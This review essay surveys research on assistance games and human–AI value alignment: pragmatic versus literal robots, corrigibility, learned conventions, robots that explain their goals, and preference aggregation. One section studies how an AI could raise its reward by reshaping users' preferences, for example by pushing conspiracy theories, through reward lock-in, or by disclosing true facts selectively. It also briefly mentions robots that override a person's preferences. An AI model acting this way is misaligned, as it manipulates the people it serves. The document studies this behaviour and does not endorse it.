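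Even at 90% the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one, so these mixtures explain only part of the result. Real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways, which nobody has identified. The experiment is also narrow, because participants were teaching another person and got no reaction from the learner while they moved, and the robots only had to guess. A robot in a kitchen would act on its guess, and its teacher could see when it had misunderstood.

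### Why a better forecast may not help

Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate model of people did not improve the pragmatic robot's guesses. They gave the robot the mixture model, which predicted the teachers' actions far better than either pure model.

A model can provably be better at predicting people's actions and yet lead to worse inferences about their goals. The example used to show this has nine observations, which we can recast as nine cooks. Three want salad, of whom two start with spinach and one starts with tomatoes. Six want soup, of whom two start with tomatoes and four wait.

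| Chance that a cook who wants soup | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| starts with tomatoes | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| waits | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Belief in soup after tomatoes, starting from 0.5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Both models have the salad cooks right. Model 1 also matches the soup cooks exactly, and it makes the nine observed actions four times as probable as model 2 does. But two of the three cooks who started with tomatoes wanted soup, so the inference from model 2 is better. The probability it gives to the nine true goals is (1/3)·(2/3)² ≈ 0.148, compared with (1/2)³ = 0.125 for model 1. (The paper prints a 3 in place of the exponent 2, which would reverse the result.)

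This example works because two errors cancel. The robot starts from 0.5, although twice as many of these cooks want soup as salad, and model 2 happens to err in the opposite direction. With the right starting belief, model 1 would also give 2/3. The general point still holds, because much of what makes a forecast accurate has nothing to do with goals. For example, a model could accurately predict how people hold a knife and still be wrong about whether they want soup or salad.

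Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be better to build robots that are easy to teach than robots that expect to be taught. Tests by Malik and colleagues support this, since a literal robot did as well as a pragmatic one when the human taught.

### What one action can tell a literal robot

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac counter that a literal robot can be impossible to correct, even for a person who knows exactly how it works. Fisac also led the work that introduced the pragmatic robot.

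In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build a shape, and the human goes first. Her first block gives no information about which shape she wants, because she doesn't care where the shape stands. The robot puts the second block on top of it. What we call the low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. What we call the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

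Let b be the robot's belief in the low shape before her second move, and suppose she puts her block at the side. A literal robot assumes that she works as if alone. Someone who wants the low shape would always do this, and someone who wants the tall one would do it half the time. The new belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the robot cannot raise it by assuming the human is more rational. In general, if k actions are best for her goal and all of them are among the m actions that are best for the other goal, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). The literal robot in the two-move kitchen game reached the same ceiling, at 0.40.

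If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, so after she puts a block at the side, the robot still guesses that she wants the tall shape and puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is sure that she wants the tall shape and completes it, so she gets the tall shape either way.

The ceiling applies to a single action. Each further such action would double the odds in favour of the low shape, so even a robot that started at b = 0.01 would favour the low shape after seven of them. The block game is too short for that. She also cannot object by, for example, putting a block somewhere absurd, because the analysis includes only the two useful placements. The paper notes that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and stop, so the move would also be a kind of correction.

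### A chain of four models

The proposed robot works through a chain of imagined players. The paper numbers them.

- H0 is a human who works as if alone, the usual expert demonstrator.
- R1 is a literal robot. It interprets actions as if they came from H0, and usually but not always picks the best response.
- H2 is a human who knows that she is dealing with R1 and chooses with its response in mind.
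- R3 is the robot that the designer actually builds. It interprets actions as if they came from H2.

Suppose b = 0.25 and R1 chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. After a block at the side, R1 believes in the low shape with probability 0.40, so it slightly prefers to put the last block on top, but it still puts it at the side 40% of the time. After a block on top, it makes the mistake of adding another on top 12% of the time. H2 can then expect these scores:

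| Her block | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The best action now depends on the goal. Someone who wants the tall shape does better by putting her block on top, although the order makes no difference to the finished shape. R3 therefore infers from a block at the side that she wants the low shape. The table below, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how strongly the robot believes this after she puts her block at the side, for different values of the β it assumes for her.

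| β assumed for the human | Literal robot (R1) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Lazarski and Fisac ran such calculations over a wide range of starting beliefs and found the same pattern. The literal belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic one approaches 1 as β grows.

The signal depends on R1 being imperfect. If R1 never made mistakes, it would build the tall shape no matter what H2 did, and she would have no reason to prefer one placement over another. With β = 10 for R1 instead of 1, her advantage from choosing the right placement shrinks to about 0.04 points. A perfectly rational human would still act on such a small difference, but a real person might not notice it.

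### When one round is enough

Normally the chain could continue with an H4 who anticipates R3, and so on. The paper proves that it can stop at R3 if the game meets two conditions. First, different goals must call for entirely different actions from H2. Second, signalling the goal must not reduce what the pair can achieve, so that after any of these actions they can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal all along. The paper calls such games action-separable.

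The proof is that R3 learns the goal from one action, which sacrifices no reward, and the two then play with full information. No pair of strategies can do better, so theirs is optimal for the whole game, however long it lasts. An algorithm checks the conditions and finds the strategies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. It avoids the planning over beliefs that makes assistance games so slow to solve.

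The conditions exclude most of the games in the earlier sections. The person must be able to signal her goal without giving anything up, but in the office a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 on her own turn to teach. There must also be at least as many human actions as goals, since no two goals may share an action, and her three actions in the office cannot separate infinitely many values of θ. The authors leave to future work games in which an action narrows down the goals without identifying a single one.

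### How far the reply answers the objection

The block game is small enough to compare both robots with both kinds of human. With b = 0.25 and players who make no mistakes, the average scores out of 2 are:

| | Human teaches | Human does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Literal robot | 1.50 | 1.50 |

These numbers match the ranking that Milli and Dragan proved. The pragmatic robot loses points when someone who wants the tall shape puts a block at the side without meaning anything by it. It gains more with a teacher than it loses with a non-teacher, so it has the higher average if more than a third of people teach.

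For other values of b below 1/3, the pragmatic robot does better only if the share of people who teach exceeds (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). At b = 0.01 that is 98%, because almost everyone wants the tall shape, and a robot that treats every block at the side as a request for the low one will annoy many people who were not asking for anything. On the coloured tiles, 70% of instructed teachers fitted the teaching model. If the same share of people teach here, the pragmatic robot does better when b is above about 0.13. Once b reaches 1/3, the two robots behave identically.

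The reply therefore does not refute the objection as a claim about average performance. Lazarski and Fisac's claim is about what a person can achieve if she knows how the robot works. With their robot, she can get either shape from any starting belief. With the literal robot and b below 1/3, she cannot get the low shape, however much she practices. What an informed person can achieve seems to me the better standard for a robot that people use every day and can learn to handle, but the worse one for a robot that strangers meet once.

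The result covers only two goals and two placements, with no human participants. In Milli and Dragan's data, people departed from a teaching model in ways nobody had predicted, and a proof about perfectly rational players cannot show that people would pick up this convention.

### Red and blue buttons

Two players who both want to communicate may still fail if they follow different conventions. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. If she expects the robot to fetch the object of the same colour as the button, she should press the button that matches the object she wants. If she expects it to fetch the object of the other colour, she should press the other button, and the robot would then be right to interpret her that way. Both conventions satisfy their equations, just as the office game allowed a robot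 that read demonstrations backwards.

People usually settle on the matching colours without discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling called such natural choices focal points. Fisac and colleagues expect robots to need them too, but their model includes no method for picking one.

The chain from H0 to R3 picks one in the block game. It starts from what a person would do alone, which the paper describes as the source of the focal point. The same method fails on the buttons. Pressing a button achieves nothing by itself, so H0 has no preference, R1 learns nothing, and H2 has no reason to choose one button over the other. The likeness between a blue button and a blue object is obvious to people but is not part of the reward.

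Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, study how much the teacher and the learner can differ before communication breaks down. Each starts with a table of how well each message fits each meaning, and repeatedly rescales its rows and columns until the numbers stop changing, as in the example where pointing at tomatoes came to mean soup. Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. They also prove that when both sides complete the rescaling, small differences between their tables lead to only small differences in what they do.

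That protection weakens if the players favour their best options too sharply. One of the paper's examples has three messages and three meanings, and the teacher's table allows only one way to give each meaning its own message. The learner's table differs in a single entry, which is 0.1 instead of 0. At the ordinary setting, the learner still understands 41% of the messages. When both sides square their tables, which exaggerates every preference, the figure drops to 32% by the paper's own method, though the paper prints 25%. It drops to zero as the preferences become absolute, because the 0.1 entry makes a different pairing look best to the learner.

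Wang and colleagues classify the pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues as a shortcut that runs one round of this process and then takes the best option. They object that when there are many goals, several may share the same best action, and that always taking the best option can make choices flip after a slight change in what the two sides assume. The classification looks wrong to me because the human in that model chooses by the Boltzmann formula and the solver looks for a fixed point at every step. Only the robot takes the single best action.

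The objection applies better to the newer method of Lazarski and Fisac, which does stop after one round and relies on perfectly rational choices. They exclude games with shared best actions. In the block game, at least, the convention is the same for every b between 0 and 1, so the two sides need not agree on the robot's starting belief.

### Learning a convention by playing

A convention can also develop through repeated play. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human and the assistant play the same short game T times. In each round, the human has a new preference θ, takes an action, and sees the assistant respond. The assistant sees her action and then the reward, but never θ.

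Letting the robot see the reward is a big change from the original assistance game, where it could not. In the button example, this change solves the problem almost at once. If the assistant fetches a red object after a blue press, it gets a low reward and tries something else next time.

Larger games are harder because they have so many possible conventions. Ten preferences and four actions on each side give 4¹⁰ × 4⁴ pairs of policies, about 268 million. The algorithms avoid searching through them by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response for each human action. A human who knows the menu picks the entry that best suits her θ. A new entry helps less when the menu already has many good ones. Fast methods for problems with such diminishing returns guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result, which is where the 63% guarantee mentioned earlier comes from.

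The human's algorithm computes good policies for both players, follows the human's part, and rarely changes these policies. The assistant never sees this plan. It runs a separate learning procedure for each human action and adjusts to whatever earns reward. Because the human's policy rarely changes and the assistant adjusts quickly, the two can settle on policies that work together.

Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% benchmark grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks like T^(−1/4). If the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets her announce a new policy through a string of actions, the shortfall per round shrinks like T^(−1/2). Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. Reaching 0.01 without the code would take 100 million rounds.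 Whether two players can match the faster rate without agreeing on anything first is an open question.

A company whose assistant handles millions of short requests might have that many rounds, but one person with a kitchen robot does not. The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance. If preferences can react to how the game has gone, the paper shows fundamental limits to what the two can learn. The assistant's part is realistic because it needs to know only its own actions and the rewards, but the human has to compute a plan for both players, which no one will do while cooking.

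### A building assistant and sixteen people

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these difficulties by studying how people actually behave. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, there are ten types of block (including air), and each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any moment. A correct change to the building earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

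The researchers needed a simulated human to train an assistant, so they recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers compared eight models of human behaviour, including the four below. A lower prediction error is better.

| Human model | Error in predicting people who build alone | House completed in 10 minutes |
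|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking with noise, close to Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-seeking models build much faster than people do and predict people badly. They also produced the worst assistants when the researchers tested each assistant with all eight models. This is a problem for the Boltzmann formula, which nearly every robot in the earlier sections relies on. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning.

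None of these models estimates what the robot believes. In the formal definition, the simulated human's action depends only on the state of the building and her goal, not on the robot's belief, which a teacher has to keep track of. In practice, the imitation models also use the history of play, so they may reproduce some habits that people showed around a human helper, but they don't select actions by planning how to teach.

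A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and it learned that acting loses points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next move, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. This assistant reduced the number of actions a simulated human needed from 245 when building alone to 179, and built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced helper built 3%.

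Sixteen people then tried it. After building a house once for practice, each person built it again alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert, in varying order. They did not know which helper they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

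Participants were most impressed by how the robot handled corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. She was just repairing her house, not trying to teach the robot, but it could still learn from the repair.

So an assistant can be useful to real people without expecting them to teach. This supports Milli and Dragan's preference for modest assumptions. The assistant is only loosely literal, though, because it learned what to expect from recordings rather than from a theory of rational choice. The study had no version trained on people who were deliberately teaching, so it is unclear whether teaching would have narrowed the gap to the human expert.

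Misunderstandings are also easier to correct in Minecraft. Building a house takes hundreds of actions, so the assistant can gather weak evidence many times, and anyone can break a misplaced block. In the four-block game, the human has one informative move and the robot's reply is final. Deliberate teaching should matter most in tasks like the four-block game, where there is little time to learn and mistakes are hard to undo.

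## What the robot can teach back

When the Minecraft assistant removed the extra blocks from a wall, the person building with it learned that it had understood her. The assistance game doesn't model this kind of learning. In the definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human knows θ from the start, θ never changes, and only the robot learns about it. The pedagogic human of Fisac and colleagues also knows what the robot believes, or can work it out, and chooses her actions accordingly. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues relax this assumption a little by having the human estimate the robot's belief as the two work together. But a real person can't see a robot's belief, so the robot may have to show it to her.

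Several papers now describe alignment as "bidirectional" or "mutual", and they use the words for three different things:

- The robot shows what it takes the goal to be.
- The robot explains its plans, so that the person can correct it.
- The person's own aims change through the exchange.

Showing and explaining do not change her goal. If her goal does change, so does what the robot is trying to achieve, and it is no longer obvious what would count as success.

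### Showing the goal by example

A robot can show its goal by acting, as a person does. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) reverses the roles of inverse reinforcement learning, so that a person watches the robot and infers its reward parameter θ*, which was either written by a designer or learned by the robot. The robot in the paper is a simulated self-driving car. A passenger who knows whether the car puts more weight on speed or on keeping its distance won't be surprised when it brakes.

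The car always drives as well as it can by its own standards, so it can't exaggerate. It can only choose which situations people watch it in. It looks for a set of situations that maximizes the observer's belief in θ*, assuming she updates her belief by Bayes' rule after each one.

For instance, suppose the observer thinks the car is equally likely to be cautious, moderate or aggressive, and it is moderate. On an empty road all three would drive alike, so she learns nothing. With another car close behind in the next lane, a cautious car would slow down and merge behind it. A moderate or an aggressive car would merge ahead, the aggressive one two metres closer. An observer who could measure that difference would be certain that the car is moderate. A real passenger can't, so she assigns a probability of 0.5 to moderate and 0.5 to aggressive. To tell them apart, she needs another example, with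 a gap so small that only an aggressive car would take it.

Huang and colleagues compared an exact observer, who rules out every θ for which the observed path is not the best, with five approximate observers. The approximate observers keep a θ, or only lower its probability, if its best path is close to the observed one. Two paths can count as close if they earn similar rewards, are near each other on the road, or use the same strategy, such as merging ahead.

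The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched examples chosen for one of the six observers, then saw six new situations with four possible paths in each. They picked the path this car would take and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted as negative if they were wrong. Only one example was chosen for the exact observer, and it taught people poorly. The best examples came from the model that keeps every θ whose path is close on the road, and they worked significantly better than the exact model's (p = 0.025). That comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers first picked the best of five models. A strict correction for this would raise the p-value to about 0.13.

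A follow-up group watched the car in eight random situations instead. The carefully chosen examples beat the random ones, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues found that this was because people who had seen the car merge ahead but never behind tended to conclude that it always merges ahead. These people did worse on merging tests than people who had seen neither. Once the researchers added examples to cover every strategy, the chosen examples did beat the random ones, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Random examples with the same coverage did not significantly beat the original random ones (p = 0.159).

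People don't reason quite like any of the six observers. Milli and Dragan found the same problem with the roles reversed, when people who taught a robot did not teach as the model predicted. The passenger in this study also has no way to object, so if the car has the wrong θ*, she will only be able to predict its mistakes. The same limit applies to *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), whose participants heard a warehouse robot describe its plan in 12 scenarios and had to predict what it would do.

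### The commander and the scouts

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a setup in which a person can answer the robots. One human commander works with three robot scouts, who must find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 × 20 tiles. Along the way, they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting gold. The weights on these goals add up to 100%, and only the commander sees them. The scouts start by assuming that each goal has a weight of 25%. They see the map as they uncover it, but the commander can't move anything on it herself.

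In each round, every scout proposes a route and, in some versions of the game, explains it. The human accepts or rejects each proposal, the scouts revise their estimate of her weights, and they move. They may propose only once per round, because otherwise she could steer them by rejecting every route except the one she wanted. The scouts always propose the plan that looks best under their current estimate, even when they would learn more from an unusual one, so she can see what they believe. If all three ignore the suspicious devices and she cares about those, she knows what to correct.

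The inference has two layers. The first assumes that she judges each proposal on its merits, by the Boltzmann formula with two options:

P(accept) = exp(β₁ θ·f) / (exp(β₁ θ·f) + exp(β₁ θ·f′))

Here f lists how well the four goals turn out with the proposed route, and f′ lists how well they turn out without it. After her reply m, the scouts make a small update of size η in the direction g(m), which makes the reply more probable.

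The other layer assumes that she is teaching. She knows how the scouts will update and prefers the reply that brings their estimate θ̂ closest to the true θ:

P(m | θ̂, θ) ∝ exp(−β₂ · ‖θ̂ + η·g(m) − θ‖²)

This adds a further step, in proportion to the difference between g(m) and the average g over all the replies she might have given:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + η·g(m) + 2β₂η² · (g(m) − average g)

A small example shows the size of the two steps. The game has only two goals, time and gold, and one scout, who proposes a detour. The detour scores 0.4 for time and 0.8 for gold, and the direct route scores 0.9 and 0.3. With weights of 50% each, both routes are worth 0.6, so the scout predicts a 50% chance that she will accept. She rejects the detour. With β₁ = β₂ = 1 and η = 0.4, the first layer raises its estimate of her weight on time to 60%, and the teaching layer raises it to about 68%.

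With a single proposal, expecting to be taught only makes the scout take a bigger step. With three proposals there are eight possible replies, and the extra step can also change direction. The average depends on the true θ, which the scouts don't know, so they substitute their own first-layer estimate. They therefore treat any reply they get as the best she could have given.

The experiment tested the explanations by giving three groups different amounts of detail. A "proposals only" group read that a scout wanted to move along the blue path. A "brief" group also read what the route was good for, such as being among the top 1% for saving time. A "full" group also read what taking the route would sacrifice in exploration and gold, and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. Of 167 students who passed the introduction, Yuan and colleagues excluded 19 for failing attention checks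 and 13 as statistical outliers, leaving 135, with 45 in each group.

They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between two rankings of the four goals. It is 1 when the orders are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs of goals are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

| | Proposals only | Brief | Full |
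|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' ranking of the goals against the true one (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pairs in the right order, ignoring ties | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| People got better at judging the scouts' weights | no | yes | yes |
| Average length of the game, in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts learned people's goals better when they explained themselves. They used the same learning method in all three groups, so the explanations must have improved people's replies. Without explanations, people understood what the scouts believed no better at the end than at the beginning. This is a problem for assistance games, which assume that a person can follow the robot's beliefs by watching it.

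Full explanations helped people understand the scouts better than brief ones did, but the scouts did not learn significantly more, and the game took ten minutes longer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people had no attention to spare for the details, or that with only eight possible replies a rough understanding was enough. The explanations had no significant effect on trust, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination anyway.

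All the scouts in the study expected to be taught, so the results can't show whether the teaching layer helped, and Milli and Dragan's data give some reason for doubt. Yuan and colleagues also leave for future work whether better alignment improved the team's performance. The set-up is a little artificial, since the commander has the weights in front of her as percentages. During the game she set four sliders to show what she thought the scouts believed, but the scouts never used her answers. If she had used sliders to show what she wanted, she could have taught the scouts her weights in one round. The method better suits a person who knows what she wants when she sees it but couldn't write it as percentages.

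Her weights, and so her aims, stay fixed throughout the game. The scouts' estimate of those weights becomes more accurate, and so does her idea of what they estimate. The game thus includes both showing and explaining.

### Mutual adaptation with nobody there

In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) object that current methods treat human thinking as fixed and make only the AI adapt. They propose, more radically, that both should change.

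Their main test is a navigation game on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. The AI does the moving but sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it. The human sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a compass direction or a number. Both receive the same reward, which is 50 for reaching the goal, minus 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 0.05 for each symbol in a message. During training, the AI's policy, the human's policy and the code they use for messages all change together. A further program acts as an instructor and sometimes intervenes. To keep either side from changing too much, the method penalises movement beyond a budget:

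penalty = λ · max(0, D(π, π₀) − τ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀, and τ is now the size of the budget. The human and the AI each have a budget.

The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of games, compared with 70.3% for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. But the "human" was another neural network. The baseline also lacked the learned code, the instructor and a component that matches the two players' internal representations, so it's unclear how much of the 15-point difference comes from the "human" adapting.

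The paper's own tests of variants raise a bigger doubt about its 85.5% success rate. Li and Song changed one setting or component at a time, in 15 ways, and every variant had an overall success rate of only 3% to 16%. Some of the changes are minor, like removing the penalty for the instructor's help, and it would be strange if each of them alone caused such a large drop. The paper describes 500 games per variant, yet all 15 overall rates are multiples of 1/32, which would fit 32 games per variant. The 85.5% result needs independent replication before anyone builds on it.

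Even taken at face value, the result is about how the two players adapt their actions and the meanings of their messages, not about values. The reward function stays the same from the first game to the last. The result therefore resembles the case of the red and blue buttons, where the players needed a shared convention.

### Experiments with people since 2025

People rarely appear in this literature. In their review, McKinlay and colleagues describe two studies in which people explored a system or interacted with it to assess alignment. In one, robots could override a person's preferences, and those that adapted to how cooperative the person was did better than purely obedient ones.

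A clearer case of a machine teaching people comes from drone racing. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have used assistance games almost exclusively for humans who teach robots. In the paper, an AI coach shares the controls with a learner and adjusts how much it helps from moment to moment. The hidden quantity is the learner's skill, and the coach's reward is how well she would fly if it stopped helping immediately. The learner wants a good lap now and is happy to rely on the coach. Because the two have different objectives, this is no longer an assistance game.

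Thirty-three people trained for about 40 minutes each, eleven with each of three coaches. Unassisted lap times fell by 27.9% with the new coach, by 11.3% with one that gradually reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and by 6.2% with one that only prevented mistakes. Only the new coach's improvement was statistically significant. The differences between coaches were not (p between 0.09 and 0.16), as one might expect with groups of eleven. The learners got better at reaching a goal they already had, a fast lap without crashes, and that goal did not change.

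*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to changing the person on purpose. Its robot estimates her trust, expectations and comfort, and its reward has one part for the task and another for her satisfaction. For example, it might slow down to regain her trust. In a small study, students were told to drive a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, while other students watched and rated its competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This shows that people notice bad driving, but not that a robot can reshape what they care about.

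In multi-agent research, Ajmeri and colleagues similarly want societies to align norms and values, both by revising norms and by prompting members to reflect on their values. They propose looking for a tipping point at which a norm permanently changes people's values, as might happen once everyone is used to a rule. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) goes further and argues that human values should evolve together with those of very capable AI. Both works are proposals and report no experiments.

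### If the robot can change what she wants

The obvious objection is that a robot that can change θ can make its job easier by changing what the person wants. Suppose the kitchen robot succeeds with 60% of soups and 95% of salads, and has an even chance of talking her out of soup and into salad. If its score depends on whether she gets what she wants at the end, trying to persuade her raises its expected score from 0.60 to 0.775. If the score depends on what she wanted when she came in, the same attempt lowers it to 0.30.

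Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem formally. They let the transition function cover θ as well as the state, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so that the AI's action can alter both. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob as he is now rates being shown them at −100. If the AI shows them, he becomes a believer and from then on rates them at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 by either standard, ten steps of conspiracy theories add up as follows:

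| Whose standard counts | Always show them | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 | 0 |
| Bob the believer | +1,000 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Assuming a fixed θ in the mathematics does not protect anyone, since a system trained on real people can still learn to influence them for higher reward.

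The original assistance game suggests the remedy in the top row, which is to freeze θ at its initial value. The robot then gains nothing by making her easier to please. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories at the start, the best policy is to show them to him forever. A therapy chatbot built this way would encourage its user's existing unhealthy habits of thought, even ones he would soon have questioned. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

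Making the system short-sighted helps in some cases. An AI that looks only one step ahead counts the −100 and leaves Bob alone. But short horizons can create incentives for other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They found that each definition either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that in many settings the best policy is to do nothing.

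Tsoi and colleagues reply that robots influence people whether or not anyone models it, and that designers can only limit influence they have modeled. They admit that a robot able to influence someone for good could use the same ability to manipulate her, and they suggest capping how fast a robot may change a person's trust. That cap doesn't limit how much she eventually changes, whereas Li and Song's budget does, because it measures the distance from the starting policy. Neither limit distinguishes a change she would welcome from one she would resent, and Li and Song leave open how large the budget should be.

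Confining the robot to showing and explaining seems to me the most practical of the replies, but explanations can also steer people's decisions. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can do this by choosing which true facts to disclose. The brief explanations in the scouting game were selective in this way, mentioning only what was good about each route. The program also chose its wording partly by how satisfied the commander said she was. None of this could do harm in the game, because the experimenters had assigned her the weights. If she had used her own, less settled preferences, she might have come to care more about time simply because the scouts kept telling her how much of it they were saving. Testing for that would mean measuring her preferences before and after the game, and again some weeks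 later.

Such a test could show that she had changed, but not whether the change was bad. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same numbers can apply to influence that most people would want. The table would be the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano practice, which a beginner hates and a pianist loves.

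## Whose values count when people disagree

Someone whose preferences change may disagree with her later self, and two people with fixed preferences can disagree just as sharply. If those two people share a tax system or a kitchen robot, it cannot give both of them what they want. Somebody therefore has to decide how to combine the members' preferences before scoring a norm or rewarding a robot on behalf of a group.

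### Four ways to combine preferences

The norm score starts from one person's preference between two states under one value. To extend it to several people and several values, Sierra and colleagues name four functions:

- p combines one person's preferences under several values into her overall preference.
- q combines several people's preferences under one value into the group's preference under that value.
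- f combines people's overall preferences into the group's overall preference.
- g combines the group's preferences under each value into its overall preference.

There are therefore two ways to calculate the overall result, person by person (p, then f) or value by value (q, then g). If every function is a plain average, both give the same answer. Sierra and colleagues warn that, in general, the answer depends on the order.

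Suppose Ana and Ben judge a proposed change to their society.

| | Fairness | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

They decide to be cautious about values, so they take the worst score across values, but they average across people. If they first take each person's worst score, they get −1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, so the average is −1, the lowest score the scale allows. If they first average the two people's scores on each value, they get 0 for both values, so the worst score is 0, which is neutral about the change.

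The order of averaging also matters when people weight the values differently. If Ana cares only about fairness and Ben only about equality, each has an overall score of 1, and so does the group. But averaging over people first still gives 0 for each value, so the group's score is 0 whatever weights are applied afterwards. The same four numbers can therefore give −1, 0 or 1, depending on how they are combined.

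Sierra and colleagues leave open which way of combining preferences is best, and they formalise the question as a search for the function that gives a set of norms the highest alignment. Taken literally, this favours functions that inflate alignment. For example, a function that reports only the highest score anyone gives under any value can never return less than an average or a minimum, and here it would return 1. Sierra and colleagues also ask which subset of agents is best aligned with given norms. The answer would show whom the norms suit, but it would be a poor way to decide whose preferences to include.

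### Meaning and importance

Ana and Ben's scores mix two kinds of disagreement. They may mean different things by "equality", or they may agree on its meaning but care about it to different degrees.

Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent values in a taxonomy, with general labels such as "fairness" at the top and properties that a program can check at the bottom. Each label and property also has an importance. In a community whose members help one another, for example, fairness might mean that nobody asks for help more than 1.25 times as often as they give it, so a member who has helped eight times may ask for help up to ten times.

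Under that rule, a member who is too ill to help anyone may never ask for help, which some people would call unfair. Members would not have seen this disagreement if they had only used the word "fairness". Osman and d'Inverno want groups to merge whole taxonomies, including the meanings, and to argue over them, but they present both tasks as open problems. They expect that a member who cannot accept the result may leave or have to live with rules based on other people's values.

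They also doubt that ordinary users could specify every detail of such a taxonomy, and would rather have an AI system learn it while people approve or correct what it learns.

### Learning one person's weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate what values mean from how important they are to a person. The grounding of m values is a vector of reward functions, R = (R₁, …, R_m), with one for each value. A person's value system is a set of nonnegative weights W, which can be scaled to add up to 1. The person's reward for an action is the weighted sum W₁R₁ + … + W_mR_m.

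In the firefighter test of the learning method, simulated agents weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The method recovered the agents' weights to within 0.002.

The other test was harder and used a network of 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The method learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so many weights explain the same routes.

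The learned weights still predicted 95% of that driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. That is good enough for a navigation system, but not for a city that wants to know how much its drivers care about sustainability, because the city would count a 15% weight on sustainability from someone who doesn't care about it at all.

### A society as a few groups

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, extend this to many people. Their model of a society has one grounding that everyone shares, and it assigns each person one of a few sets of weights. People with the same weights form a cluster.

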